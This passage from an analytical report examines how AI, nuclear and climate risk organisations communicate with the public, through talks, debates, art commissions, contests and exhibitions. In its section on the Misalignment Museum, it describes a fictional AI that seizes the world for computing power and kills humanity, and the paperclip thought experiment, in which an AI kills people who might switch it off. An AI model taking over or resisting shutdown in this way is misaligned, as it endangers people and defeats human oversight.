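| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject and raised their estimate. Familiar and unfamiliar people had started with similar estimates, so a starting point near the top of the scale does not explain why most of the experts did not change their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to follow the objections raised in the conversation. That is possible, but only two of the ten experts did change their estimates, which is too few to show that experts in general become less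 worried.

### How much of the shift is real

The Harvard audience was unusually worried before anyone had spoken. Its median estimate was in the 40–60% range, whereas Kestin and Soares note that the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The researchers' question didn't include the assumption about unimpeded companies, and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but most of a gap that wide is probably due to self-selection, since a book with that title attracts people who are already worried. Similarly, in *Some thoughts from a university AI debate*, an organiser of a student event at University College London recalls that about two thirds of the audience raised their hands when asked who thought AI was an existential risk.

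In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, by contrast, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Respondents to the Harvard survey said whether AI risk should be *a* global priority, which people can agree to without ranking it above any other issue. The survey therefore gives little idea of whether the talk made AI risk a more pressing issue for them, and Jain's figures suggest that most worried voters don't see it as pressing.

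The study had no comparison group. This matters less than usual because only about an hour passed between the surveys, so outside news can hardly explain the change. Demand effects are the bigger problem, because people answered the same question again after an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped to alarm them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and point out that anonymity reduces it. Kestin was also the moderator and Soares the speaker, with a book and a cause to promote. None of this suggests that they handled the data badly, and they are frank about most of the study's weaknesses, but an outside pollster would have been more convincing.

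They are somewhat reassured that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they read as a sign that beliefs really changed. This is weak evidence, because someone who wanted to please the speaker might well claim to be both more worried and more certain. People who had heard only a little about the subject before gained the most confidence, 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.3. An hour with one side's best advocate may not justify that much extra certainty, even if the advocate is right.

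A less obvious flaw is that people answered the question about familiarity after the event. Someone whose view had just changed might decide they had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone whose view hadn't changed might feel they already knew what was said. That alone could produce part of the pattern in the table. Asking the question at the start would have avoided this.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the average, which moved by 6.4 points, is the better guide to the size of the change. The scale groups answers into ranges, so the median can only jump from one range to the next, and a person who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

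Even that describes only the 89 people who answered twice. The other 91 may have arrived late, left early, or lost interest in the survey because the talk had not affected them. If none of them changed their minds, the average shift across all 180 people in the hall was 6.4 × 89 ÷ 180, or about 3 points. This is a cautious assumption, since some of the 91 may have changed their minds as much as the 89 did.

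The result that holds up is mainly the one for newcomers. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard a little moved up and none moved down. If each of the nine had been equally likely to go either way, all nine would have moved up only once in 512 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But with only fifteen people, the share of similar newcomers who would move up could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths, and some of them would do so out of politeness. It is reasonable to believe that a talk like this makes newcomers more worried by the time they leave, but nobody asked them again later, so whether the worry lasts is unknown.

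The makeup of the audience may be the most useful finding for an organiser. Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the subject, while 42 had heard a great deal or called themselves experts. The invitations went mostly to Harvard's arts and sciences community and the bookshop's mailing list. Organisers who want to reach newcomers would probably gain more by finding a different audience than by improving the talk.

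Most American evangelicals reject the idea that humans are changing the climate. In *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change*, Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb (2019) showed a recorded lecture by an evangelical climate scientist to undergraduates at three evangelical institutions in New York State, Texas and Canada. On almost every question, the students moved towards accepting human-caused climate change, and the most conservative group moved as much as the others. Most of the gains were still significant a month later.

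Removing the lecture's Christian framing made almost no difference, so Hayhoe and colleagues suggested that the setting, a religious college with a faculty sponsor, may matter more than religious language. If so, a church or a trade union could be a better host for a talk on AI than a university bookshop. The study shares one weakness with Harvard's. Physics World notes that Doug Hayhoe is the father of Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist well known for giving such talks to evangelicals.

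### Audiences that vote twice

Soares answered objections from a moderator, which is easier than debating an opponent who wants to win. Some debate series poll the audience before and after a debate to measure how opinions change. At Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate, people vote anonymously for or against a motion or say they are undecided, according to Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022). The side whose share of the vote rises more wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

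The best-known debate of this sort on AI took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Support for the motion fell, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners by a three-point swing.

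That swing, from 67% in favour to 64%, is almost certainly too small to mean anything. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email. They first reported 61% in favour and later corrected it to 64%. If nobody had changed their mind, but half of the sceptics and only 44% of the worried had replied to the email, the result would still have been 64%.

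The same figure could also have arisen if the two teams were equally persuasive. If one person in ten on each side had switched, the larger side would have lost more people than it gained, and its share would have fallen from 67% to just under 64%. O'Connell points out in *Winning a Debate* that before-and-after totals don't show who switched to which side, so the official winner of a debate may have lost a larger share of its original supporters than the other side did.

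Still, Bengio and Tegmark clearly failed to win over the audience, even though 92% had said they might change their minds. Von Wendt, who sides with them, thinks their arguments were unfamiliar and needed explaining, while Mitchell could rely on ideas everyone already knows, such as that people have always feared new technology. A reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell made better points. The vote doesn't show which explanation is right.

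Climate campaigners have long suspected that the debate format works against them. Before the journalist George Monbiot spoke in a 2009 debate in the same series, Easterbrook noted in *Liveblogging the Monbiot v Lomborg debate* (2009) that Monbiot had often objected to debating climate change because the other side only has to sow doubt. A speaker can make ten weak claims in the time it takes to answer one. Support for Monbiot's side then fell by eight points in paper ballots from 1,100 people, according to Innovative Research Group's *Debate erodes belief that climate change is mankind's defining crisis* (2009). The motion made it easier to lose votes, since someone could think climate change very serious and still doubt that it was humanity's *defining* crisis. The Rosenkranz Foundation's *Standing the Heat* reports that a 2007 debate on whether global warming was a crisis at all went even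 worse for the scientists.

Campaigners sometimes gain from debates. When The Spectator held one on a motion sceptical of climate concern, the motion's supporters won the vote easily, but most of the undecided sided with its opponents. Carbon Brief's *The Spectator debate* reports that the scientists' team got the word "hysteria" removed from the motion beforehand, which was sensible because wording matters so much in a debate.

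The campaigner Rebecca Johnson has been on both the losing and the winning side of public debates on nuclear weapons. In London in 2007, she argued that Britain did not need its Trident nuclear missiles. Evans (2007), in *The Intelligence2 Debate*, records that undecided audience members went overwhelmingly to the side that wanted to keep them. In January 2024, Johnson spoke at the Cambridge Union against the motion that nuclear weapons had made the world safer. Realist Revolt's *Debating at Cambridge*, by a teammate, says that a clear majority supported the motion in an early straw poll but that it lost by 171 votes to 55. *Nuclear Weapons have not made the world safer* (2024), from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), also says that the early poll favoured the weapons. Both accounts of the Cambridge debate come from the winning side, and neither gives the poll's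 numbers.

The largest measured swing towards worry about AI came in a 2016 debate on the motion "Don't trust the promise of AI", but it is hard to interpret. In an account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an audience member remembered the double negative causing confusion, so some people may have voted the wrong way at first. Others did change their minds, including the reporter who wrote Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*. The motion also concerned trust in AI generally, which is much easier to doubt than human survival.

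| Debate | More worried or anti-nuclear side | Other side | Undecided or abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not a crisis, 2007 | 57% → 42% | 30% → 46% | 13% → 12% |
| Britain doesn't need Trident, 2007 | 40% → 37% | 41% → 60% | 19% → 3% |
| Climate change as the defining crisis, 2009 | 61% → 53% | 39% → 47% | no such option |
| The Spectator's climate debate | 22% → 32% | 63% → 64% | 15% → 5% |
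| Don't trust the promise of AI, 2016 | 30% → 59% | 41% before | 29% before |
| AI as an existential threat, 2023 | 67% → 64% | 33% → 36% | no such option |
| Nuclear weapons made the world safer, 2024 | minority → 65% | majority → 21% | 14% after |

Worry fell in four of these debates and rose in three, so the subject doesn't seem to determine the direction. The audience's initial split predicts the direction better. In all six debates where one side began with a clear lead, the side that was behind gained more, while the Trident audience began almost evenly split. Part of this is arithmetic, because the larger side has more supporters to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, since equal rates of switching would narrow a lead but never reverse it, and the side that was behind took the lead in 2007, 2016 and 2024. People who arrive with the majority view may have heard fewer good arguments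 against it.

These seven debates are not a proper sample, since they are only the ones that somebody wrote up. But if the pattern holds, it is awkward for organisations whose events attract people who already agree with them. At Harvard, where one guest made the case and a moderator raised objections, a worried audience became more worried. In Toronto, where two prominent scientists argued the other side, a worried audience became very slightly less worried. Debates suit an organisation that wants to know whether its arguments survive criticism and accepts that it will lose some, but one that only wants to raise concern would do better to avoid them.

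### Discussion among a cross-section of the public

Audiences at all these events choose to attend, and a debate also distracts them with a contest. A Stanford group has avoided both problems by recruiting a cross-section of the public to discuss an issue in small groups. In a 2021 project on climate, participants answered 72 questions, read a briefing, talked online in 104 moderated groups and then answered the questions again. *Americans Support Climate Policies When Asked* (Tyson and Mendonca, 2021) also reports a comparison group of 671 people.

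Euronews' *Can talking about climate change help us to agree on solutions?* (2021) reports that people of all backgrounds moved towards climate action on almost all the questions. The Stanford Woods Institute's *Q&A America in One Room Climate Change* says that Republicans, the people a climate lecture is least likely to attract, moved most dramatically. Almost the reverse happened in the 2007 and 2009 debates. The briefing and the moderators may explain some of the difference. The lack of a winner may too, because people with no side to defend don't lose by changing their minds.

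The climate project had no later follow-up, but an earlier project did. Its organisers brought together more than 500 randomly chosen registered voters for a weekend to discuss five national issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Alice Siu, Norman Bradburn and colleagues, reports that about a year later the participants differed significantly from a comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they had voted. The researchers attribute this to greater engagement with politics in general. A weekend of discussion with travel paid is a much stronger treatment than an hour-long lecture, and it costs far more per person than most campaign groups could afford.

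## How artists and risk organisations work together

People who attend lectures or debates on nuclear weapons or AI usually care about the subject already. Organisations work with artists partly to reach everyone else, and what the public sees depends on who pays for the work and who decides its message. An organisation may host a project by finding the money, hiring an artist and lending its experts, or it may offer a prize and invite open submissions. Some experts make the art themselves, and some artists and curators start on their own and look for donors as they go. The Bulletin got the design of the Doomsday Clock for free, but organisations can't count on such donations.

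### The Bulletin as host

For decades, artists from around the world sent the Bulletin work for its covers and pages. Rachel Bronson, then its president, said in Creative Santa Fe's *Three Questions with Rachel Bronson* (2018) that the magazine lost many of these connections and its in-house knowledge of art when it went digital in 2009. A small team in Chicago began planning a new arts programme in about 2016. On 12 July 2018, Bronson met six people from the arts for a four-hour discussion in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The goal was to launch that programme, according to Creative Santa Fe's *Creative Voices Roundtable*. The Bulletin now calls it the Arts + Science Initiative.

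Bronson expected images, films, songs and comedy to get the public involved. The public would then demand action, and political leaders would be unable to ignore the subject, but Bronson offered no evidence for these later steps. In the interview, Bronson also wanted the art to be "scientifically grounded" and as technically sophisticated as the Bulletin's articles, so the Bulletin would connect artists with its scientists. Bronson's model was Stanley Kubrick's nuclear comedy *Dr. Strangelove*, which, according to the interview, began with an article that Kubrick read in the Bulletin.

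The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says the Initiative's projects include an exhibition about the Doomsday Clock at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, a climate exhibition, a season of classic disaster films, and an art book fair display centred on a rare rose named "Atom Bomb". The Bulletin cites the Clock as an example of how art and design can create change, but there is little evidence for this.

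### A mushroom cloud in Times Square

The Initiative's most visible project so far is probably Amnesia Atómica, an exhibition built around an inflatable mushroom cloud. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Amnesia Atómica*, the idea came from a workshop programme run by N Square, a network of people who work on ending the nuclear threat. The Bulletin commissioned the Mexican artist Pedro Reyes to make the 30-foot (9-metre) cloud. Reyes called it *ZERO NUKES* and put those words at the top in the languages of the countries thought to have nuclear weapons.

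Reyes and Bronson unveiled it in Mexico City in February 2020 with Mexico's foreign ministry, on the anniversary of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. The pandemic delayed the New York showing by two years, to 17–24 May 2022.

Times Square Arts' *Amnesia Atómica NYC* (2022) lists eight supporters, including the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the David Rockefeller Fund. Times Square Arts, which puts on public art in the square, provided the site. The Bulletin and about a dozen campaign groups provided the expertise, and Pedro Alonzo curated the exposition.

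The artist, Reyes, came up with the slogan, and he chose zero because the numeral is the same in many languages. "Zero" goes further than the Bulletin usually does. In its 2026 Clock statement, the Bulletin asks the United States and Russia to resume talks on limiting their arsenals, which falls far short of abolition. Times Square Arts called the sculpture a symbol of "a single non-controversial cause", avoiding the destruction of life on earth. Almost everyone supports that cause, but many people dispute that abolishing nuclear weapons is the way to achieve it. Smeltz and colleagues found that many Americans think the weapons make their country safer.

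Performers gave hip hop, storytelling and spoken word under the cloud on five afternoons. For two days campaigners staffed stalls, and in a nearby office visitors could put on a headset and relive the 38 minutes in January 2018 when people in Hawaii believed a missile was coming. Visitors could also scan a printed code with their phones to get scripts for contacting their representatives, which is more practical than the advice the Bulletin's board gave at the 2026 Clock announcement. They could also vote on what time the Clock should show.

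Reyes also made 12,075 rocket-shaped balloons, one for each nuclear weapon then thought to exist. To get one, a visitor had to post a picture of the sculpture with the project's hashtags or follow one of the groups online. This was a clever way to spread the image, but it makes the online response hard to interpret, because a count of posts would include an unknown number from people who wanted a free balloon.

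The site's great advantage was its audience. *Amnesia Atómica NYC*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had a stall there, says that hundreds of thousands of visitors pass through Times Square every week. Hardly any of them would have come for arms control, so the people who saw the cloud were largely not self-selected, although those who stopped had chosen to.

At the same time, Reyes brought the campaign to a different crowd with two booths at the art fair Frieze New York. The booths displayed photographs of the 1982 disarmament rally in Central Park and the sculptor Isamu Noguchi's plans for an unbuilt memorial to the dead of Hiroshima. Reyes also sold old protest badges for $5.

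News coverage reached a wider public but treated the project mainly as art. The Bulletin lists six pieces, including two about Reyes at Frieze and one on the outfits at three New York galas. *A mushroom cloud rises over Times Square* (Sutton, 2022) reported that "the entire point" was to make a distant and abstract risk tangible. WNYC's *A mushroom cloud balloon in Times Square* (2022) described a "horror comedy mashup" of a bouncy castle and a nuclear explosion.

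Press coverage got some of the facts wrong. Artnet News' *‘No One Should Have the Power to Kill Us All’* (2022) twice used "nuclear power", evidently to mean nuclear weapons. It also quoted Reyes as saying that a 100-megaton bomb would be 500 times bigger than the Hiroshima bomb. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, so the right figure is more than 6,000. A host can check the art for accuracy but has much less control over what the artist tells reporters.

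The week's effects are unknown. The MacArthur Foundation's *Arts Expo Creates Public Engagement on Nuclear Challenges* credits it with "meaningful conversations with the public" but gives no figures. The timing would also have made the results of any simple survey hard to interpret. Reyes told Fuentelsaz, in *Inflatable mushroom cloud in heart of Big Apple dramatizes nuclear threat*, that when the work began in 2019 people thought the team "a little crazy" for reviving a subject from the past. By May 2022 Russia had invaded Ukraine, which gave New Yorkers a strong reason to worry about nuclear war regardless of the balloon. Interviewers could still have run a modest test by asking random people leaving the square that week, and others leaving it a week after the cloud came down, to name the problems that worried them most.

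In autumn 2022 Swedish activists exhibited the sculpture *ZERO NUKES* to argue that their country had not thought through the nuclear consequences of joining NATO. The Bulletin takes this as a sign of the work's versatility and impact. It does show versatility, but it also shows that a sculpture with a two-word message can easily be used in a dispute that its commissioner did not have in mind.

### A string quartet and an online panel

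On 16 July 2025, 80 years after the first nuclear test, the Kronos Quartet played at the University of Chicago to close a meeting of Nobel laureates on preventing nuclear war. Between the pieces, nuclear specialists read from a Hiroshima clergyman's diary, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, and a speech by a former commander of US nuclear forces. The Nobel Laureate Assembly's *Kronos Quartet — Hard Rain* says the aim was to reach people "who might not otherwise engage with traditional policy discussions".

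A concert at the end of a conference is an odd way to reach people who have given little thought to nuclear weapons, but the organisers also released a recording of Bob Dylan's "A Hard Rain's A-Gonna Fall" with nearly 50 other artists, including Ringo Starr, Willie Nelson and Iggy Pop. The quartet has since developed the concert into a larger programme with the Bulletin, according to MKI Artists' *A Hard Rain*. That seems a better way to reach them, because people who buy tickets to hear a famous quartet come for the music, and many may not have thought much about the subject.

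The quartet's founder, David Harrington, joined an online discussion on 15 January 2026, twelve days before that year's Clock announcement. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Art + Science*, the discussion was about how to use art to draw attention to global threats and how to support artists "in the most trying of times". The other speakers were Bulletin president Alexandra Bell, novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, and Lovely Umayam, an artist who also works on nuclear policy.

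### Experts who are also artists

Umayam has worked on nuclear safeguards at the US Department of Energy, managed nuclear security research at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and advised the United Nations on disarmament. Umayam founded Bombshelltoe, a venture that combines nuclear policy with the arts. Bombshelltoe won first prize in a US State Department competition for new arms control ideas in 2013, and has since shown work at MoMA PS1, a contemporary art museum in New York.

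When the artist is also the expert, nobody has to explain missile policy to them or check the work for errors, and Bronson's condition that art should be scientifically grounded is largely met without extra effort. But few people can do both jobs well. An artist who also advises governments may be less free to embarrass them, though this is a guess based on incentives, and nothing in Umayam's record shows it.

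These collaborations can also bring the artist very close to the institution. For the Bulletin's 2024 fundraising dinner, Umayam made a landscape collage from cut-up images from its old covers and articles on nuclear risk, climate and biosecurity. In *Artist statement for Conversations Before Midnight 2024*, Umayam (2024) called the piece "a token of gratitude" for the work of the Bulletin's experts. It suited a dinner for supporters, but it wasn't meant to alarm or persuade people outside that group.

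### Contests and what their rules reward

In a contest, the organisation pays only the winners, and it sets the message in advance through the brief and the judging criteria. The Future of Life Institute has run three contests with different aims.

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute ran a *Worldbuilding competition* because it thought films and books showed the future as "overwhelmingly dystopian" and wanted hopeful alternatives. The rules set every entry in 2045, when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any task a human can, had existed for at least five years. There had been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future was looking bright. Entrants therefore could not conclude within the rules that AGI was a mistake or that it had never arrived. They wrote a timeline of events from 2022 onwards, two accounts of a day in someone's life and answers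 to set questions, and added a picture, video or piece of music. The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries.

The second contest, the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), had nearly the opposite brief. Entrants had to help an audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Superintelligence here means a system that outperforms even the best human experts at a very wide range of mental tasks. Nine judges scored entries on how well they conveyed the risks, how scientifically accurate they were, and how easily they could reach large audiences. Conveying the risks mattered most, and the institute warned that entries weak on this were "very unlikely to succeed". The recommended reading included arguments against the risks, mainly so that entrants could answer a sceptical audience.

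More than 180 entries came in, and six winners shared $70,000. The grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, a short film by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd about television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning explains why it might be dangerous. The setup works well because the characters can raise a beginner's objections. The other winners were two explanatory videos, a set of magazine covers from the future, a multimedia story and a graphic novel with a discussion guide for classrooms. All of them had to work online, and several judges complained when an entry ran long.

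The third contest, in autumn 2025, was narrower still because entrants had to engage with a single essay, *Keep the Future Human*, in which the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, calls for closing "the gates on AGI and superintelligence". Aguirre and colleagues were also the judges. According to Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, they wanted work that would spread the essay's ideas and motivate real-world action. Suggested entries included an animated summary, a comic-book version and a plank for a political party's platform. Following the earlier complaint about length, there was a limit of 20 minutes.

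This contest also put more emphasis on distribution. Judges considered each entrant's plan for reaching an audience, and promising plans could receive grants of $500 or more. Winners had to publish within the same 48 hours, and anyone who recruited another entrant got a $30 gift voucher. By 2025 the institute was running something closer to an advertising campaign with freelance contributors, whereas in 2022 it had asked artists to imagine where AI might lead.

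An invented story shows how much the rules matter. Suppose that a novelist writes about an engineer who spends forty years in dread of a superintelligent machine, and the machine never harms anyone. The same manuscript would have very different chances in different contests:

| Contest | What the organisers wanted | Prize money | Chances of the harmless machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | A bright 2045 with AGI | Up to $100,000 | Good, if the world around it is happy |
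| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | An account of how superintelligence might threaten humanity | $70,000 | Very poor |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Work that spreads one essay's ideas | Over $100,000 | Very poor |
| Write Before Midnight, 2025 | Fiction with some link to a threat the Bulletin covers | $5,000 | As good as the writing |

The Bulletin ran the last contest itself. The rules, given in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Write Before Midnight* (2025), allowed stories to be dystopian or utopian, comic or tragic, romance or horror, and the link to catastrophe did not have to be central. Robinson, the judge, chose seven stories, including one about a chatbot that runs for president and one in which a lake talks to a young lawyer. The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, wrote in his introduction to the stories that protecting civilisation was important and that "Filling civilization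 with art and the humanity it fosters is important, too" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter, 2026).

Other organisers have been as open as the Future of Life Institute about the kind of work they want. The climate magazine Grist asks writers for "a clean, just future", according to Locus' *Imagine 2200 Contest Winners* (2022). The security magazine Inkstick wanted stories that would make readers worry about nuclear weapons again, and announced the winners with the words "we are all now terrified. Well done." Companies with an interest in AI also run contests. Google helped launch a 2026 film prize for hopeful visions of a future with technology, and the winning entry was about a boy who uses code to recreate his dead mother's voice. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) reports more than 2,500 entries and a prize of $100,000 plus $2.5 million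 to produce a feature film, far more than any AI risk group's contest has offered.

A contest is cheap for an organisation. The 2024 prize money came to less than $390 per entry, and most entrants were paid nothing. It is less clear how much of the work would have been made without the contest. Karl von Wendt, one of the winners, had already written about why Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark lost their Toronto debate, and the maker of another commended film had begun it before the contest opened. But the YouTuber who won with an interview of Bengio thought Bengio would probably not have taken part without the contest.

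The institute sensibly advised entrants to test a prototype on their intended audience, but it did not test the entries this way itself. Judges decided which entries conveyed the risks effectively, and most of the judges already worked on AI or in communications. For a few thousand dollars, the institute could have shown each finalist to a few hundred randomly assigned strangers, then asked them what superintelligence was and whether it worried them.

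### The museum that apologised for the apocalypse

The Misalignment Museum opened in San Francisco in March 2023 without a risk organisation in charge. Audrey Kim, its curator, had become interested in AI safety while working at Cruise, a self-driving car company, and put the show together in four months with money from an anonymous donor. In AI safety, "misalignment" means that an AI's goals differ from what people want.

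In the exhibition's story, an AI seizes most of the world to get more computing power, kills nearly everyone, realises that this was wrong, and builds a museum in memory of the dead. A caption visible from the street read "Sorry for killing most of humanity". Inside, Mission Local found a sculpture of two people embracing, made from about 15,000 paper clips. It refers to a well-known thought experiment in which programmers tell a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI kills people because they might switch it off and because their atoms could be made into more clips. Visitors could also kneel and talk to an AI that answered as God, or watch tins of Spam type a story with mechanical hands.

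Kim was unsure whether the events in the plot could happen, and thought it "highly unlikely" that an AI would ever take her apart for paper clips. But she thought advanced AI could destabilise or even destroy civilisation in other ways, and hoped something tangible would help people understand it. She also wanted visitors to think about digital privacy, which has little to do with extinction.

Artists can honestly stage a story they doubt, as novelists do, and few visitors probably mistook a repentant robot's museum for a forecast. But people may remember the paper clips and conclude that the worry is silly. The Future of Life Institute made that argument against unrealistic scenarios in its 2024 brief, saying they were unlikely to motivate an audience to take the issue seriously. One visitor on the opening night, who had a master's degree in computer engineering, thought it was reasonable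 to be worried but found it hard "because it's very far away". That is one person's view, and several of the others the reporter quoted also worked in technology, so the opening provides little evidence of how the show affected a wider public.

The museum sold a hundred tickets for its opening within two days, and a venture capital firm, Factorial Funds, committed $250,000. Kim hoped to raise $2.5 million by 1 May for a permanent home, but that money doesn't seem to have arrived in time. In the autumn the museum reopened for two months beside the Chase Center basketball arena, by then as a registered charity with free entry, according to Funcheap's *SF’s AI-Themed “Misalignment Museum” Opening at Thrive City*. The Vendry's *Misalignment Museum* still describes it as raising funds for a permanent exhibit. An independent curator can choose a stranger and funnier message than most organisations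 would approve, but has no institution to keep the exhibition open afterwards.

### Should art carry a message?

Critics argued about whether humour trivialises serious dangers long before AI risk became a public concern. In his essay *Commitment* (1962), the German philosopher Theodor Adorno attacked a Bertolt Brecht play that retold Hitler's rise as a story of gangsters running a vegetable racket. Adorno thought the joke made fascism look small and accidental, and so made the play's politics false. A critic could similarly object that a mushroom cloud resembling a bouncy castle makes the nuclear threat look small.

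Reyes had a practical reason for the material, since an inflatable is easy to move and put up. Bronson's admiration for *Dr. Strangelove* suggests another reply, that comedy can make people feel the danger of the arms race as well as its absurdity. But Kubrick had an hour and a half to show how a war might start, while passers-by see a balloon in Times Square for a few seconds, so the balloon depends much more on the stalls and performers around it.

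Another complaint is that the cause becomes an excuse for weak art. The art historian Claire Bishop argued in 2006 that critics were judging socially engaged projects by how ethically artists worked with people, and neglecting whether the results were good art. The 2024 superintelligence contest could be criticised on similar grounds, because none of its three criteria was about artistic quality. The institute seems to have noticed this, and listed "creative execution" as a criterion the following year.

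Aguirre says the contests are for teaching. "Creative approaches and art are powerful tools for education here," he told FAD Magazine in 2024. Art can serve that purpose without being great, as long as people learn from it. On whether they do, the institute has published judges' opinions but no audience measurements.

Artists may also object to working under instruction, which can be detailed. Psychologists, for example, helped to shape the commission for Pollution Pods, a climate installation. Reyes clearly doesn't feel coerced. He called one of his Frieze booths the "Agit Prop Pop Up" and spoke of giving campaigners a "megaphone". Harrington, according to The Tonearm, has always seen the string quartet as a vehicle for social transformation. Both artists are sincere, but they already agreed with the cause. A sculptor who believes that nuclear weapons keep the peace would be unlikely to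 get or want a commission from a disarmament campaign.

Mecklin's remark about filling civilisation with art suggests another way to judge stories. If they are worth publishing for their own sake, a story that persuades nobody has not failed. This view is attractive to an editor and probably produces better fiction. It is harder to defend to a donor who gave money to make nuclear war less likely, and the Bulletin publicly describes its Initiative as sparking "citizen engagement". An organisation can value stories both for their own sake and for their effect on the public, but it ought to decide which standard applies before it judges a project.

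### Artists with their own quarrel with AI

Many artists first encountered AI as a competitor. Late in 2022, a member of the Bulletin's staff wrote that image generators had brought "an ambivalent mix of pleasure and despair" to people who make a living from images (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In February 2025, more than a thousand musicians put their names to an almost silent album protesting a British government plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. The protest was not about the risk of extinction.

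*Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (May, 2026) reported that a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI-generated art had split creative workers "down the middle". Even artists who study AI closely often start with its effect on culture. *Four artists explore AI's effect on culture* (Harris, 2026) describes a new fellowship on that subject at the Serpentine, a London gallery.

These artists and the groups that warn of catastrophe both want governments to restrain AI companies, and both object to firms imposing a technology on people who never agreed to it. They have sometimes campaigned together. After California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models in 2024, the actors and filmmakers Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Mark Ruffalo wrote that the veto should be "a call for activists to assemble", which the Future of Life Institute quoted to its subscribers in *Illustrating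 Superintelligence* (2024). The institute also counts actors among the supporters of its later statement against unsafe superintelligence.

Artists and risk organisations seek different remedies, though. An illustrator whose work went into a training set may want payment, a right to refuse, or protection from losing commissions. A company could grant all of that and still build a dangerous system, since a model trained entirely on licensed pictures is no easier to control. And a treaty that banned superintelligence but did not restrict today's image generators would not help the illustrator.

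Risk groups can also offend the artists they hope to recruit by accepting AI-generated work. The Misalignment Museum showed many works made with AI, and one of the two artists behind its paper-clip sculpture called art-generating software a powerful tool that artists were only beginning to explore. The Future of Life Institute allowed AI-generated material in its 2024 and 2025 contests if entrants disclosed it. In 2025, entrants rated their use of AI from 0, "not even spellcheck", to 10, meaning that AI had generated the whole entry. This policy is consistent for an organisation that mainly fears superintelligence and does not object to image-generating software. But an illustrator who has just lost a client to such software may not want to enter a contest that a poster made with it could win.

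## What visitors to climate artworks feel, intend and do

Organisations that commission art about nuclear weapons and AI have published very little about how it affected viewers. Researchers have studied climate art more closely, largely because of Climart, a project that brought artists together with psychologists at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. Its psychologists surveyed visitors at a Paris art festival in 2015, and later commissioned an installation and measured its effects.

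### Thirty-seven works in Paris

ArtCOP21 was a festival of climate art that accompanied the UN climate negotiations in Paris in December 2015. For *Does activist art have the capacity to raise awareness in audiences?*, Sommer and Klöckner collected 874 questionnaires from people looking at 37 of the festival's visual works, with between 15 and 38 people at each. Some works were in museums and galleries, and others were in parks, in a church or on a canal. Visitors rated from 1 to 7 how strongly a work made them feel each of ten emotions, such as hope, awe, guilt and anxiety. They also said whether it made them reflect and whether it made them think about their own role in climate change.

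The researchers averaged the ten feelings for each work and then used cluster analysis, which puts items with similar profiles together. One work fitted nowhere and they left it out. The other 36 fell into four groups, which the researchers named:

| Group | Works | What the works shared | How visitors reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comforting utopia | 8 | Playful and colourful, with dreams of a better future; several let visitors take part | Fairly happy and hopeful, with little guilt and little reflection |
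| The challenging dystopia | 12 | Dark colours, metal, death and destruction | The most guilt, anger and anxiety, and the least hope |
| The mediocre mythology | 13 | Mixed materials, myths, the Earth as a whole | Nothing strong either way |
| The awesome solution | 3 | Colourful, beautiful nature, with solutions to a problem | The most positive feelings and the most reflection, with some sadness |

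The three works that scored best were Cicia Hartmann's *Mur Vegetal*, a carpet of flowers made of upcycled material, and two works about the loss of species, *Blue Whale* and Eric Tourneret's *Honey Roads*. According to Sommer and Klöckner, these works differed from the rest because they showed nature as beautiful, made the effects of human behaviour visible and suggested something people could do about them. *Blue Whale* and *Honey Roads* also stood outdoors, where people could come across them without planning to look at art.

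That is useful advice for an artist, but only 62 people rated those three works. After grouping the works, the researchers looked for shared features using a long checklist and counted any feature that two of the three had, so some would match by chance. They also tried several clustering methods and kept the one whose groups were easiest to interpret. In follow-up tests, the three works differed clearly from every other group on surprise, reflection and thinking about one's own role. They differed clearly only from the dystopian works on happiness, hope and inspiration.

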